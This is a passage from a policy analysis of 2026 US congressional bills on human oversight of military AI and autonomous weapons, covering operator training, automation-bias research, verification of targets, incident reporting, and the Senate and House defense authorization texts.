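Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics told Defense One that the bill mostly writes down long-standing norms but might check the Pentagon's "full embrace" of AI companies. How far it did so would depend partly on what Congress found out. The committees would learn a lot about what a system is for, how it performed in tests and who is accountable for it, but much less about its results in use. The bill doesn't require the Department to report how often a system is wrong in use, how many outputs analysts escalated, or whether anyone died because of an error. A yearly briefing must cover "the implementation of this section", which could include this information but doesn't have to. The logs would contain many of the answers, but the committees would have to know what to request. Schiff's bill would instead require written after-action reports twice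 a year.

The public would learn almost nothing directly, because the bill doesn't require the Department to publish any of the notices or to write them in unclassified form, as Slotkin's bill does for waivers. Secrecy makes sense for a vulnerability that a company hasn't fixed, and the bill directs the secretary to protect such information. It is harder to justify for the list of uses the secretary designates as high-consequence, which would reveal little to an enemy. The clearest public record would come from a request to field a banned weapon, because Congress would have to vote on it publicly.

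## Senator Kelly's two bills: operators who understand the system

Gillibrand's rule on uncertain results depends on analysts who can tell when software might be wrong. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced two bills about that ability on 4 June 2026. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4682, would require the Department of Defense to build systems that people can oversee and to train the people who oversee them. The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4683, or the WARP Act, would require the Department to study how AI affects military skills. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, joined Kelly on the WARP Act.

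### Responsibility defined as an ability

In place of "appropriate levels of human judgment", S. 4682 uses "ultimate human responsibility", and defines it by what a commander or operator must be able to do:

- understand the weapon's "operational context", through training and through design and testing features that help people understand it;
- "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the system's use of force;
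- ensure that the weapon complies with US and international law, safety rules and rules of engagement.

For example, an operator who sends a tank-hunting drone over farmland without knowing that it is harvest time lacks the understanding the definition requires, even if the drone has a working off switch. The definition is more concrete than the directive's standard, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its defense bill.

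Despite its name, the standard doesn't make anyone responsible for a strike. The Department would meet it if someone could have stopped the drone, whether or not that person tried. S. 4682 also has no counterpart to the designated commander in Schiff's bill. Zaza Tsotniashvili, the professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that without accountability mechanisms the committee's version might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

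The definition also has a large loophole. People must be able to supervise or stop the weapon "when appropriate given system design", and the bill repeats those words in three of its design rules. A contractor could build a drone with no radio link and then argue that supervision isn't appropriate given the design. How far the rule applies therefore depends on the design it is supposed to constrain. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat with a similar bill in the House, says in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, a press release from Kelly's office, that an operator could "always oversee, override, or shut down" an autonomous weapon, but the Senate text doesn't guarantee that.

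All the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Read literally, this qualifier covers even the rule that weapons must operate lawfully, although other law would still bind the Department. S. 4682 has no waiver, but the qualifier could have much the same effect, because a program office could decide by itself that a stop button was impracticable.

### Design, testing and records

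Unless the qualifiers exempt it, a system must let people supervise it, stop it, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. It must also give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand and control it. These rules cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so they probably apply to Maven, but they fit it poorly because the definition concerns force used "by the system" and Maven only recommends targets.

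The director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the Department could field it. The director would need to find that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility and meets the Department's reliability standards. A team must also attack the weapon as an enemy would, with jamming, false signals and cut communications. The bill requires retesting after any significant software update or change in operational environment, which works better than retesting on a fixed date when software changes every few weeks.

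Within 18 months, the director must publish testing standards online, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". The benchmarks could be the bill's most important provision for operator competence, but the certification doesn't depend on them, so a weapon could be certified even if its crews scored badly.

S. 4682 requires systems to keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions. The wording is close to Schiff's, but the records need not identify a commander and are required only as far as "practicable". They are meant to let reviewers check whether people could exercise ultimate human responsibility, so a useful record would show how long an operator had to decide and what was on the screen. Like Schiff's bill, S. 4682 doesn't set a retention period or assign anyone to review the records.

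The bill is more specific about incidents. The secretary must require reports of malfunctions, "human-machine interaction failures", and cases in which a system selected a target that its commander did not intend or the rules of engagement did not allow. Units must report such a selection even if nobody fired. For example, if an analyst noticed that a system had selected a water truck after labeling it as a missile launcher, the unit would have to report the mistake. Over time, these reports could show which mistakes people catch, but they would not include mistakes that nobody notices.

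### What operators would have to learn

S. 4682 would require "rigorous" training for commanders and operators, with regular assessments of how well they identify targets, judge threats and conduct attacks manually. It would also create formal training programs on autonomous systems. These would have to include certification in "human-machine teaming, not just system operation", practice without GPS or reliable communications, exercises at the combat training centers, and retraining whenever software changes. Operators could report doubts about a system's reliability or its controls without fear of reprisal.

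The assessments measure whether people can do the job when the machine is unavailable or unreliable, not whether they notice mistakes when it seems to be working. An operator might identify tanks perfectly from photographs and still approve a wrong recommendation after two hundred correct ones. Certification in teaming could test for this, but the bill doesn't define teaming or set a pass mark. It also doesn't set a deadline for starting the training or bar operators who fail from using the system.

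### The WARP Act: a duty to study

The WARP Act covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. The Department must choose which roles to study by identifying those in which people are most likely to lose skills by relying on AI, taking into account the time and cost of recovering those skills. It must compare people who regularly use AI with people who do the same tasks without it, and look for signs of overreliance, misplaced confidence and reduced awareness of what is happening around them. It must also judge whether current training prepares people to work when AI fails.

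Researchers must measure performance before people use AI, during routine use, and after the AI is taken away, and then measure how long people need to return to their starting level. This is a sound way to detect lost skill, but a measurement from before AI use will be hard to get for analysts who have used Maven for years. Another gap is that the bill permits, but does not require, experiments that give people wrong recommendations and count how many they accept.

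The assessment must start by 1 August 2027. An initial report is due one year after enactment, and a second, with results from studies that follow people over time, after three years. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Department started as late as allowed, it would have five months to produce the initial report, which must include preliminary experimental findings.

Just Security calls these the most robust provisions on operator competence in the Senate bills. They are the most thorough on research, but they don't require the Department to change any training. A senior official must oversee "the integration of findings" into policy, which is the closest the bill comes to requiring action. The reports must recommend changes and name an office to handle each one. If the study found that drone crews lose half their skill in a year, the Department could report this, brief Congress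 within 90 days and leave the training unchanged. S. 4682 does require training, but neither bill refers to the other, so the training need not reflect the research.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives Patriot missile batteries as an example of too much trust. Their automated tracking and identification errors contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. Established practice had been to default to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error. According to that paper, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

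Kahn and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could change their answer, and did so in 23 percent of cases.

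People with the least background in AI changed their answers in response to AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The estimated rate peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore increase reliance on AI, which is a reason to be wary of short introductory courses. But the differences are modest, few participants were near the top of the scale, and the rate doesn't distinguish between following good and bad advice.

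Practice seemed to matter too. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers on AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. This gives some support to S. 4682's assessments of manual skill, but it isn't proof, because the experiment didn't randomly assign people to different amounts of practice.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the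 public.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). It is sensible to give more weight to a better-tested system, which suggests that operators should see a system's test results. S. 4682 requires information about status and decision logic but doesn't mention error rates.

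The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45 percent of trials. That figure is harder to interpret because the number of trials suggests that it includes nearly every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's original answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as rejecting the advice. The experiment may therefore provide little evidence about whether cadets distrust good systems.

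The study also can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with (77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent), they took the test three years later, and there was no comparison group of untrained cadets. Neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other factors. The test lasted about 12 minutes and involved no danger, and it could not measure what happens when software misses a target and gives no alert.

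### Training and explanations

Medicine offers more evidence, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a confirmed diagnosis. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a radiography experiment in which correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so less experienced people seem to need more protection from its errors. However, reading an X-ray differs from choosing a target, and a targeting analyst may never learn whether an answer was right.

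General instruction about AI may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical research, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. Completing such training therefore doesn't prove that someone can catch errors. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial couldn't test this because all the physicians had received it.

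Explanations are not a dependable fix either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. It also describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. Seeing a program's "decision logic", as S. 4682 requires, may help an engineer investigate a failure afterward but not help an operator notice it in time.

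Operators' confidence is also a poor guide to whether a system has worked correctly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people oversee an AI agent on programming tasks, where it either failed visibly or produced work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The study is small and didn't involve weapons, but it suggests that operators need to learn which checks expose which faults, since telling them to stay alert would probably do little.

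*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice, and asking clinicians to form their own view before they see the AI's. This approach is promising because it trains the skill that automation bias undermines, but it is a recommendation, not a tested result. S. 4682 would allow such exercises under "human-machine teaming" without requiring them.

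### Whether people lose skills

The evidence that AI erodes skills is mixed, which supports studying the question, as the WARP Act proposes. Most of the best data come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on a video screen. Sánchez cites a Polish study of examinations done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4 percent afterward. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

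Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a design much like the one in the WARP Act. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
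|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it started, once the analysis accounted for differences between patients. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could be as low as about 23 percent, which would be a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some decline, and a few of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

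AI might even improve training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, linked early training with AI to better colonoscopies later. The effect could depend on whether people had the skill before they started using AI, and on how often they still practice without it. A targeting analyst who never works without software may lose more skill than a doctor who used it for a hundred examinations. None of these studies tested these possibilities, but the WARP Act's longer studies could.

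### What a competence standard would measure

Just Security criticizes the bills for not describing what effective training involves or how it should address automation bias. Researchers haven't yet identified a training course that works, so Congress would have trouble writing a curriculum into law. It could more easily require the Department to measure whether operators can do the job, however they learned it.

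A single accuracy score would be as misleading for operators as a combined error count is for drones. In a hypothetical example, two operators each review 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Operator who accepts everything | Operator who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 180 of 180 | 162 of 180 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
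| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 2 |

Both score 90 percent, but one approves ten times as many wrong targets. A standard should separately measure how many wrong recommendations an operator rejects and how many right ones the operator accepts. Without the second measure, an operator could pass by rejecting everything. The standard should also test the operator without the software, as S. 4682 already requires, and include cases where the software misses targets or civilians.

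The test's mistakes should be about as rare and as convincing as those in real use. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who expects one in ten recommendations to be wrong will check them more carefully than one who has seen hundreds of correct ones. Some of the test's mistakes should come with high confidence scores, because Gillibrand's escalation rule would miss those.

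A realistic test of whether operators catch a system's mistakes takes time. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, an operator must review 1,000 to see 20 mistakes, which takes more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. Even then, an operator who catches 18 of the 20 might have a true catch rate of anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The Department could spread the test over several training sessions and combine results from many operators when it judges the system itself. It might require only a minimum score from individual operators and give harder tests to those who score close to it.

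Existing provisions in S. 4682 could cover most of this. The published benchmarks for human-machine teams could include both rates, and the director could refuse to certify a weapon whose trained crews fall below them. Retraining after a software update could end with a new test, because an update may replace the mistakes operators have learned to spot with new ones. The bill would still need to bar operators who fail from using the system until they pass, and to require someone outside their unit to run the test, since a commander short of crews has a reason to pass everyone.

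## The House proposals: checking AI targets against another source

Even a well-trained operator needs something to check a recommendation against. Kelly's bills would train and test operators but don't require a second source of information about a target. The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9729, a short House bill, would require one for five years. Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, announced it on 17 July 2026. Five days later the House passed its version of the NDAA, which mostly orders the Department of Defense to write its own rules.

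H.R. 9729 would make any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" subject to "human command responsibility", a phrase it doesn't define. The secretary of defense would have to set up procedures to:

1. identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force;
2. make sure there is "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever someone decides to use such a system to kill;
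3. ensure, for five years, that a commander or operator verifies any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

The bill doesn't define an AI-enabled system either. Its headings refer to AI-enabled weapons, but the rule itself doesn't use the word "weapon". Courts usually give a provision's text more weight than its heading, so the rule probably covers a strike that Maven recommends and a pilot carries out.

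### What "or" allows

Oversight is the weakest of the three options, and the "or" would let the Department choose it every time. An officer who reads an hourly summary of what a drone has attacked is arguably overseeing it. The sponsors and the press have described a stricter requirement. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026), from Rep. Tom Barrett's office, promises "meaningful human oversight", and Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that humans would make the final decision. The bill doesn't use the word "meaningful" or require humans to make the final decision.

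Changing "or" to "and" might still not require human approval of each attack, because the required human involvement applies to the "decision to use such a system". A commander who launches a drone over a valley to hunt tanks has already made that decision, so the launch might satisfy even the human-in-the-loop option. To require approval of each attack, a bill would have to refer to the decision to attack a particular target.

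The duty to identify who is responsible for "terminating" an attack suggests a stricter reading, since it seems to imply that someone can stop the weapon. But the Department could also name a responsible officer for a missile that nobody can stop after launch.

Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) defends the flexible wording. Eric Wesley, a retired Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defense technology company, imagine a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against armored vehicles for one hour. The commander sets boundaries, target characteristics, confidence thresholds and abort procedures, and the system records every action. They argue that the commander can exercise better judgment this way than an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to click in response.

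Wesley and Poynton are right that a rushed approval may be worthless. But "oversight" in H.R. 9729 doesn't require any of the limits in their example. They want Congress to require such limits, with the strictest direct review for weapons that operate in populated areas or select people as targets. That would be a better rule than the bill's "or", which lets the Department pick the weakest option for the most dangerous weapons.

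Their comparison of accuracy is less convincing. They write that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by identifying 80 percent of the vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. A pass mark for soldiers and an experimental result for algorithms provide little evidence of how either would perform in smoke or among farm vehicles.

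### Which sources count

If software labels a truck in a satellite image as a missile launcher, an analyst following the verification rule might check drone video of the truck or ask a unit that can see it. The bill requires only a source that AI did not "exclusively" generate, which is a looser standard than the "non-AI source" Axios describes.

Almost any source passes that test. A satellite image passes because it comes from a camera, even if software chose it from thousands of others, sharpened it and drew a box around a truck. A report that a language model drafted from intercepted calls would probably pass once an analyst had edited it. Some looseness may be unavoidable. Just Security notes that AI can enter the targeting cycle early, so analysts might have few sources left if the second one had to be free of any AI processing.

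The wording leaves a larger gap, because "secondary" may describe only "source" and not "data". On that reading, the analyst could verify the truck with the same image the software had labeled. A second look might catch a wrong label, but it would not show that the launcher drove away after the image was taken, or that a building has since become a school. Reporting on the strike in Minab points to outdated intelligence, which rechecking the same data would not correct.

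The value of a check depends mostly on whether the second source is likely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong (these numbers are invented). If a separate sensor mistakenly confirms one in ten of those, five wrong targets remain. If an analyst who has already seen the label looks at the same picture and mistakenly confirms eight in ten, 40 remain. Both checks would satisfy the looser reading of the bill. A radar whose output comes entirely from a different AI program might be a good independent check but fail the bill's test.

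Congress could instead require data from a different sensor or a human report, either of which must be recent enough to show the target's current state. It could also require a record of the source the operator used. H.R. 9729 does not require this record.

### Autonomous weapons and the five-year limit

Requiring verification could restrict autonomous weapons far more than the human oversight rule does. If a drone chooses which tank to attack after launch, the operator has no particular target to verify beforehand. If "any target" means each tank, the operator must check each one after the drone finds it and before the drone attacks. The drone would then in effect be semi-autonomous for five years, and it could not attack while an enemy was jamming its radio link.

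The Department would probably prefer to read "target" as a type of target. A scout's recent report of an armored unit in the valley would then be enough to confirm a tank the drone identified there. The drone would remain useful, but the check would no longer catch its mistakes, such as taking a tractor for a tank.

H.R. 9729 has no waiver, so a secretary who found the strict reading unworkable would have good reason to adopt the loose one. Barrett's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), offered to the House defense bill a month earlier, would have barred autonomous weapons from "offensive lethal force" without appropriate levels of human judgment. The secretary could have waived that ban if an "imminent threat" to national security required it, with notice to Congress within five days. Congress would therefore have known about a waiver, but it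 may not learn of a lenient reading of H.R. 9729.

The five years would start on the day the bill became law. The bill sets no deadline for the procedures, though a report due after a year must include them. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, units might not start checking targets until the end of that year, and the duty to check them would end at the start of 2032. After that, the Department could choose whether to keep checking targets, but the rules on oversight and on identifying who is responsible would continue.

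The bill doesn't explain why the duty ends after five years. The end date doesn't depend on error rates, though the sponsors may expect software to improve by then. Better software would still need checking, because people tend to miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate. The duty could therefore expire when operators are least likely to notice a rare mistake.

An expiry date can be useful if it makes Congress look at the evidence and decide whether to renew. Here, Congress would get only the one-year report, which must describe how far the new rules have "prevented or delayed" the use of force but need not include the number of wrong targets that operators caught. If the software misidentified a school as a barracks and an operator caught the error, the operator would have prevented a use of force, and the report could present that as a drawback of the rules. A second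 report in the fourth year, listing how many targets operators rejected and why, would help Congress much more.

### The missile defense exemption

None of these rules would apply to "a United States missile defense system" or to other defense systems designed to intercept, deflect or engage missiles, munitions or "other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which leaves no time to consult a second source. Wesley and Poynton point out that the exemption is a concession to their main argument, that some attacks can't wait for a person to approve them.

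Lack of time is a good reason to drop the target check, but the exemption also removes the duty to identify the responsible officer, which the Department can do before any missile arrives. The exemption would also cover Patriot batteries, despite their fatal errors in 2003.

The phrase "other weapons" could widen the exemption further. A tank firing at American troops is a weapon used against them, so the Department might call a tank-hunting drone a defense system. The words "intercept" and "deflect" suggest that the sponsors had incoming fire in mind, and adding "incoming" would remove the ambiguity.

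### What the House defense bill requires

The House passed its NDAA, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026). The Arms Control Association calls it the "sparer" of the two chambers' bills. The version the House Armed Services Committee reported in June, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has three sections on safeguards for military AI.

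Section 1524 would give the secretary a year to update the Department's policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would have to cover AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for developing targets and matching weapons to them. This would close the directive's largest gap. It would leave a smaller gap for tools that weren't intended for such decisions, such as an office chatbot that an analyst starts using to compare targets.

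The policies must address nine subjects, including override mechanisms, audits, testing, periodic review and training in "calibrated reliance", which means trusting software about as much as its performance warrants. But section 1524 lets the Department decide how strict most of these rules are. Requirements for approval must be "appropriate and operationally responsive", and those for operator intervention must be "realistic and combat-effective". Several Senate bills would require new tests after a major software change. Section 1524 instead requires procedures for "rapidly fielding" the changed system, though it also requires testing that fits the risk.

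The reporting requirement is better because it would give Congress a regular account of decision-support software as well as weapons. Twice a year through 2032, the secretary would have to report which systems and uses the Department had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

**Section 1502** would create a department-wide program for reporting AI failures. Rep. Sara Jacobs championed it, and her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026) confirms that it was in the bill the House passed. She reintroduced it as a separate bill in August. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert on an early draft, calls the program the first of its kind.

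Schiff's bill would set up an incident repository but does not define an incident. Section 1502 defines the term broadly, to include unintended harm, operation outside authorized limits, failure to disengage on an operator's command, and near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. Personnel must report incidents "promptly", and the Department may not retaliate against service members, employees or contractors who report in good faith. If a program labeled a water truck as a launcher and an analyst caught the error, the near-miss clause would probably require a report.

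A designated official would then classify each incident as needing a local, program-level or department-wide response. Only a department-wide classification would require a corrective plan and proof that any fixes are in place "before continued operational use". The official could therefore keep a faulty program running by classifying its problem as program-level.

The annual reports to Congress, from 2027 through 2031, must describe each incident that killed or injured an American service member. They need not describe incidents that killed or injured only civilians, so Congress might see those only in the totals.

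**Section 1089** is the weakest of the three. It would give the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group 180 days to write doctrine, or guidance on how forces fight, for "unmanned autonomous systems". The Pentagon formed the group from Replicator, a Biden-era drone program that it dissolved in 2025 after technical and purchasing problems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The doctrine would have to address tactics, force structure, maintenance and "compliance with safety and legal requirements", but the section adds no such requirements of its own. The doctrine would also be due about six months before the policy under section 1524, so the group might have to write tactics before it knew that policy's rules.

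### A rule in law or an order to write one

| | H.R. 9729 | Section 1524 of H.R. 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Follow three procedures when using force | Write policies on nine subjects |
| Software that recommends targets | Probably covered | Expressly covered |
| Second source for targets | Required for five years | Not required |
| Who can loosen the rule later | Congress, though the Department writes the procedures | The Department |
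| Reports to Congress | One, after a year | Twice a year through 2032 |

An order to write policy has advantages because the Department knows its systems better than Congress does and can set different rules for a drone and a planning program without waiting for a new law. But the president has instructed the Department to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Section 1524 does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the secretary could delete that standard from the directive and still cover all nine subjects.

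H.R. 9729 and section 1524 both leave the procedures to the secretary, and both call for identifying the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. Under H.R. 9729, the Department would break the law if it stopped identifying them in 2029. Section 1524 orders only a single update, so the Department could probably stop by revising the policy again.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules, it could make them expire after a year or two so that lawmakers have to revisit them. Expiry dates suit rules on technical questions, such as what counts as an independent source when most intelligence has passed through AI. They are much less suitable for the duty to identify a responsible officer, because better software won't make that duty obsolete and a deadlocked Congress could let it lapse by accident.

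## The 2027 defense authorization bill and which safeguards it kept

The House defense bill mostly orders the Department of Defense to write rules on military AI, whereas the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote many of the rules itself. The committee finished marking up its version of the NDAA on 10 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, though other reports date the final vote to 11 June. Its bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), puts most of its AI safeguards in section 1647, which would add a section 4577 to title 10, as Coons and Reed had proposed. The committee's Republican majority accepted this language into the bill's base text.

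Negotiators from both chambers released an agreed bill on 8 December 2026. The wording of its AI sections was not available for this comparison, so this report leaves open whether the bill kept the safeguards below. The Senate's negotiators started from the June text, and it shows which ideas committee members from both parties could accept.

### What the committee took from each bill

| Safeguard in section 1647 | Closest source | What the committee changed |
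|---|---|---|
| Policy of using AI as much as practicable | Coons and Reed | "Continuous and rigorous" human oversight became "appropriate" oversight |
| Ultimate human responsibility | Kelly | Little, and the words "when appropriate given system design" remain |
| Two risk levels | Coons and Reed | The level now affects how much testing a system needs |
| Reviews before development and before fielding | Directive 3000.09, through Coons and Reed | The secretary can pick a different reviewer, and nobody can waive the updated legal review |
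| Operator training | Kelly | Tests of manual skill remain, but certification in human-machine teaming does not |
| Incident repository | Kelly and Schiff | Kelly's reportable events go into a central repository like Schiff's |
| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Coons and Reed | The ban also covers detonation, as Slotkin's does |
| Limit on domestic surveillance | Coons and Reed | The warrant requirement is gone |
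| Ban on lethal force without human judgment | Slotkin, Coons and Reed | No waiver |

The committee's most important deletion, which the table omits, was an exemption Coons and Reed had proposed for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. It would have applied if the secretary found the weapons safer than supervised ones and no defense committee objected. The deletion also removed the objection procedure, which was almost certainly unconstitutional. The tenth exemption now covers weapons, such as ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, that steer themselves to a target "individually designated by a human operator" and do not choose among possible targets.

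The bill only partly codifies the Department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI, although the committee's summary says that it "codifies in statute" that process (Senate Armed Services Committee). The directive requires several senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, to approve a weapon at each stage. Section 1647 lets one official decide after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That official is either the under secretary for research and engineering or someone else the secretary picks. The text sets no minimum rank for the secretary's pick and does not bar someone who runs the program under review.

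In other ways the reviews are stricter than the directive's. Each verification lasts three years, and the text omits the deputy secretary's waiver for urgent military need. But it keeps several drafting problems from the Coons and Reed bill. The review before fielding doesn't include test results, and the duty to repeat a review covers weapons that the directive's process exempted but not weapons it approved.

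The change to the risk levels is of limited use because hardly any weapon covered by section 1647 could honestly qualify as Level 1. Twelve testing requirements apply in full at Level 2, but at Level 1 they apply only as far as they are relevant to what the system does and where it will operate. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose "little to no risk" to human life, and another clause limits the section to lethal autonomous weapons.

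The lighter testing therefore matters mainly for software, and the criterion for classifying software doesn't include risk to life. Suppose a program calculates the angle and timing of a strike. Officials could classify it as Level 1 if they judged that the unit could carry out the mission without it, even though a wrong calculation might cause a bomb to hit a house.

### Two standards for human control

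Section 1647 uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" for different purposes. Personnel must exercise appropriate human judgment, the reviews check for it, and the ban on lethal force depends on it. Ultimate human responsibility applies to how the Department designs and employs a system.

The Arms Control Association says the framework elaborates on the directive's undefined standard by requiring supervision, ways to intervene, backup manual control, information for operators, and records. These design rules come from Kelly's bill.

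But the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and violating one would not necessarily violate the ban on lethal force. A drone with no radio link might be exempt from the supervision rule because of its design, as it might be under Kelly's bill. The Army could also argue that a commander who studied the valley before launch exercised appropriate human judgment. The committee could have closed this gap by adding ultimate human responsibility to the ban and deleting the reference to system design.

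The records rule has a smaller flaw. Records of target selection, decision logic and operator actions must let reviewers check compliance with "subsection (a)", but in section 1647 that subsection states the general policy on AI, while the responsibility standard is in subsection (c). Reviewers could clearly check whether a strike complied with the law of war, but it is less clear that they could check whether the operator had any real chance to stop it.

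The committee kept the core of Kelly's proposal on training. The Department must rigorously train commanders and operators and regularly assess how well they identify targets, judge threats and conduct attacks without the software. Operators must be able to report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal. Section 1647 leaves out Kelly's requirements for practice without GPS, retraining after software changes, published benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together, and certification by the testing director before fielding. The Department could satisfy the training rule without measuring whether operators catch the software's mistakes.

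Kelly and Cotton's WARP Act fared better. Section 1649 of the Senate bill requires an assessment of how AI affects military skills to begin by 1 August 2027, the same deadline as in their bill. According to the committee's summary, a senior official would oversee the effort.

### Which weapons and software the section covers

The Coons and Reed bill applied to AI capabilities of almost every kind, which is how a program for booking dental appointments could end up in its higher risk category. The committee narrowed this considerably. Section 1647 covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in "lethal targeting engagements" to support any of these steps:

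- validating a target, which means confirming that it meets the legal and military criteria for attack;
- deciding to attack it;
- locating, identifying and tracking it before the attack;
- working out the timing, geometry and limits of the attack.

(The text joins the steps with "and", so a literal reader might require a program to support all four. The drafters probably meant any of them.)

These steps come late in the targeting cycle. A program that searches drone footage and flags a truck as a possible missile launcher runs earlier. The Department could argue that the program only suggests targets and that validation begins when an analyst checks them. The better argument is that the program supports validation, because the text defines validation to include verifying a target's "identity and status", and the truck's label is a claim about its identity. Still, a program that selects which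 of 10,000 vehicles an analyst sees might escape the rules, even though it has more influence on who gets attacked than one that calculates a bomb's angle.

The exemptions create more doubt because they still include systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven is not a weapon. If that exemption covered targeting software, the policy, the general duties, the reviews and the testing rules would not apply to software that the committee had deliberately included. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, so they would probably not read the exemption that way, but deleting it would be safer.

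The section's definition of "autonomous weapon systems" can also exclude some weapons. It follows the directive but adds that a weapon is not autonomous "solely because" it uses autonomous terminal guidance (steering in the last part of its flight) to acquire and track a "target class" that an operator chose.

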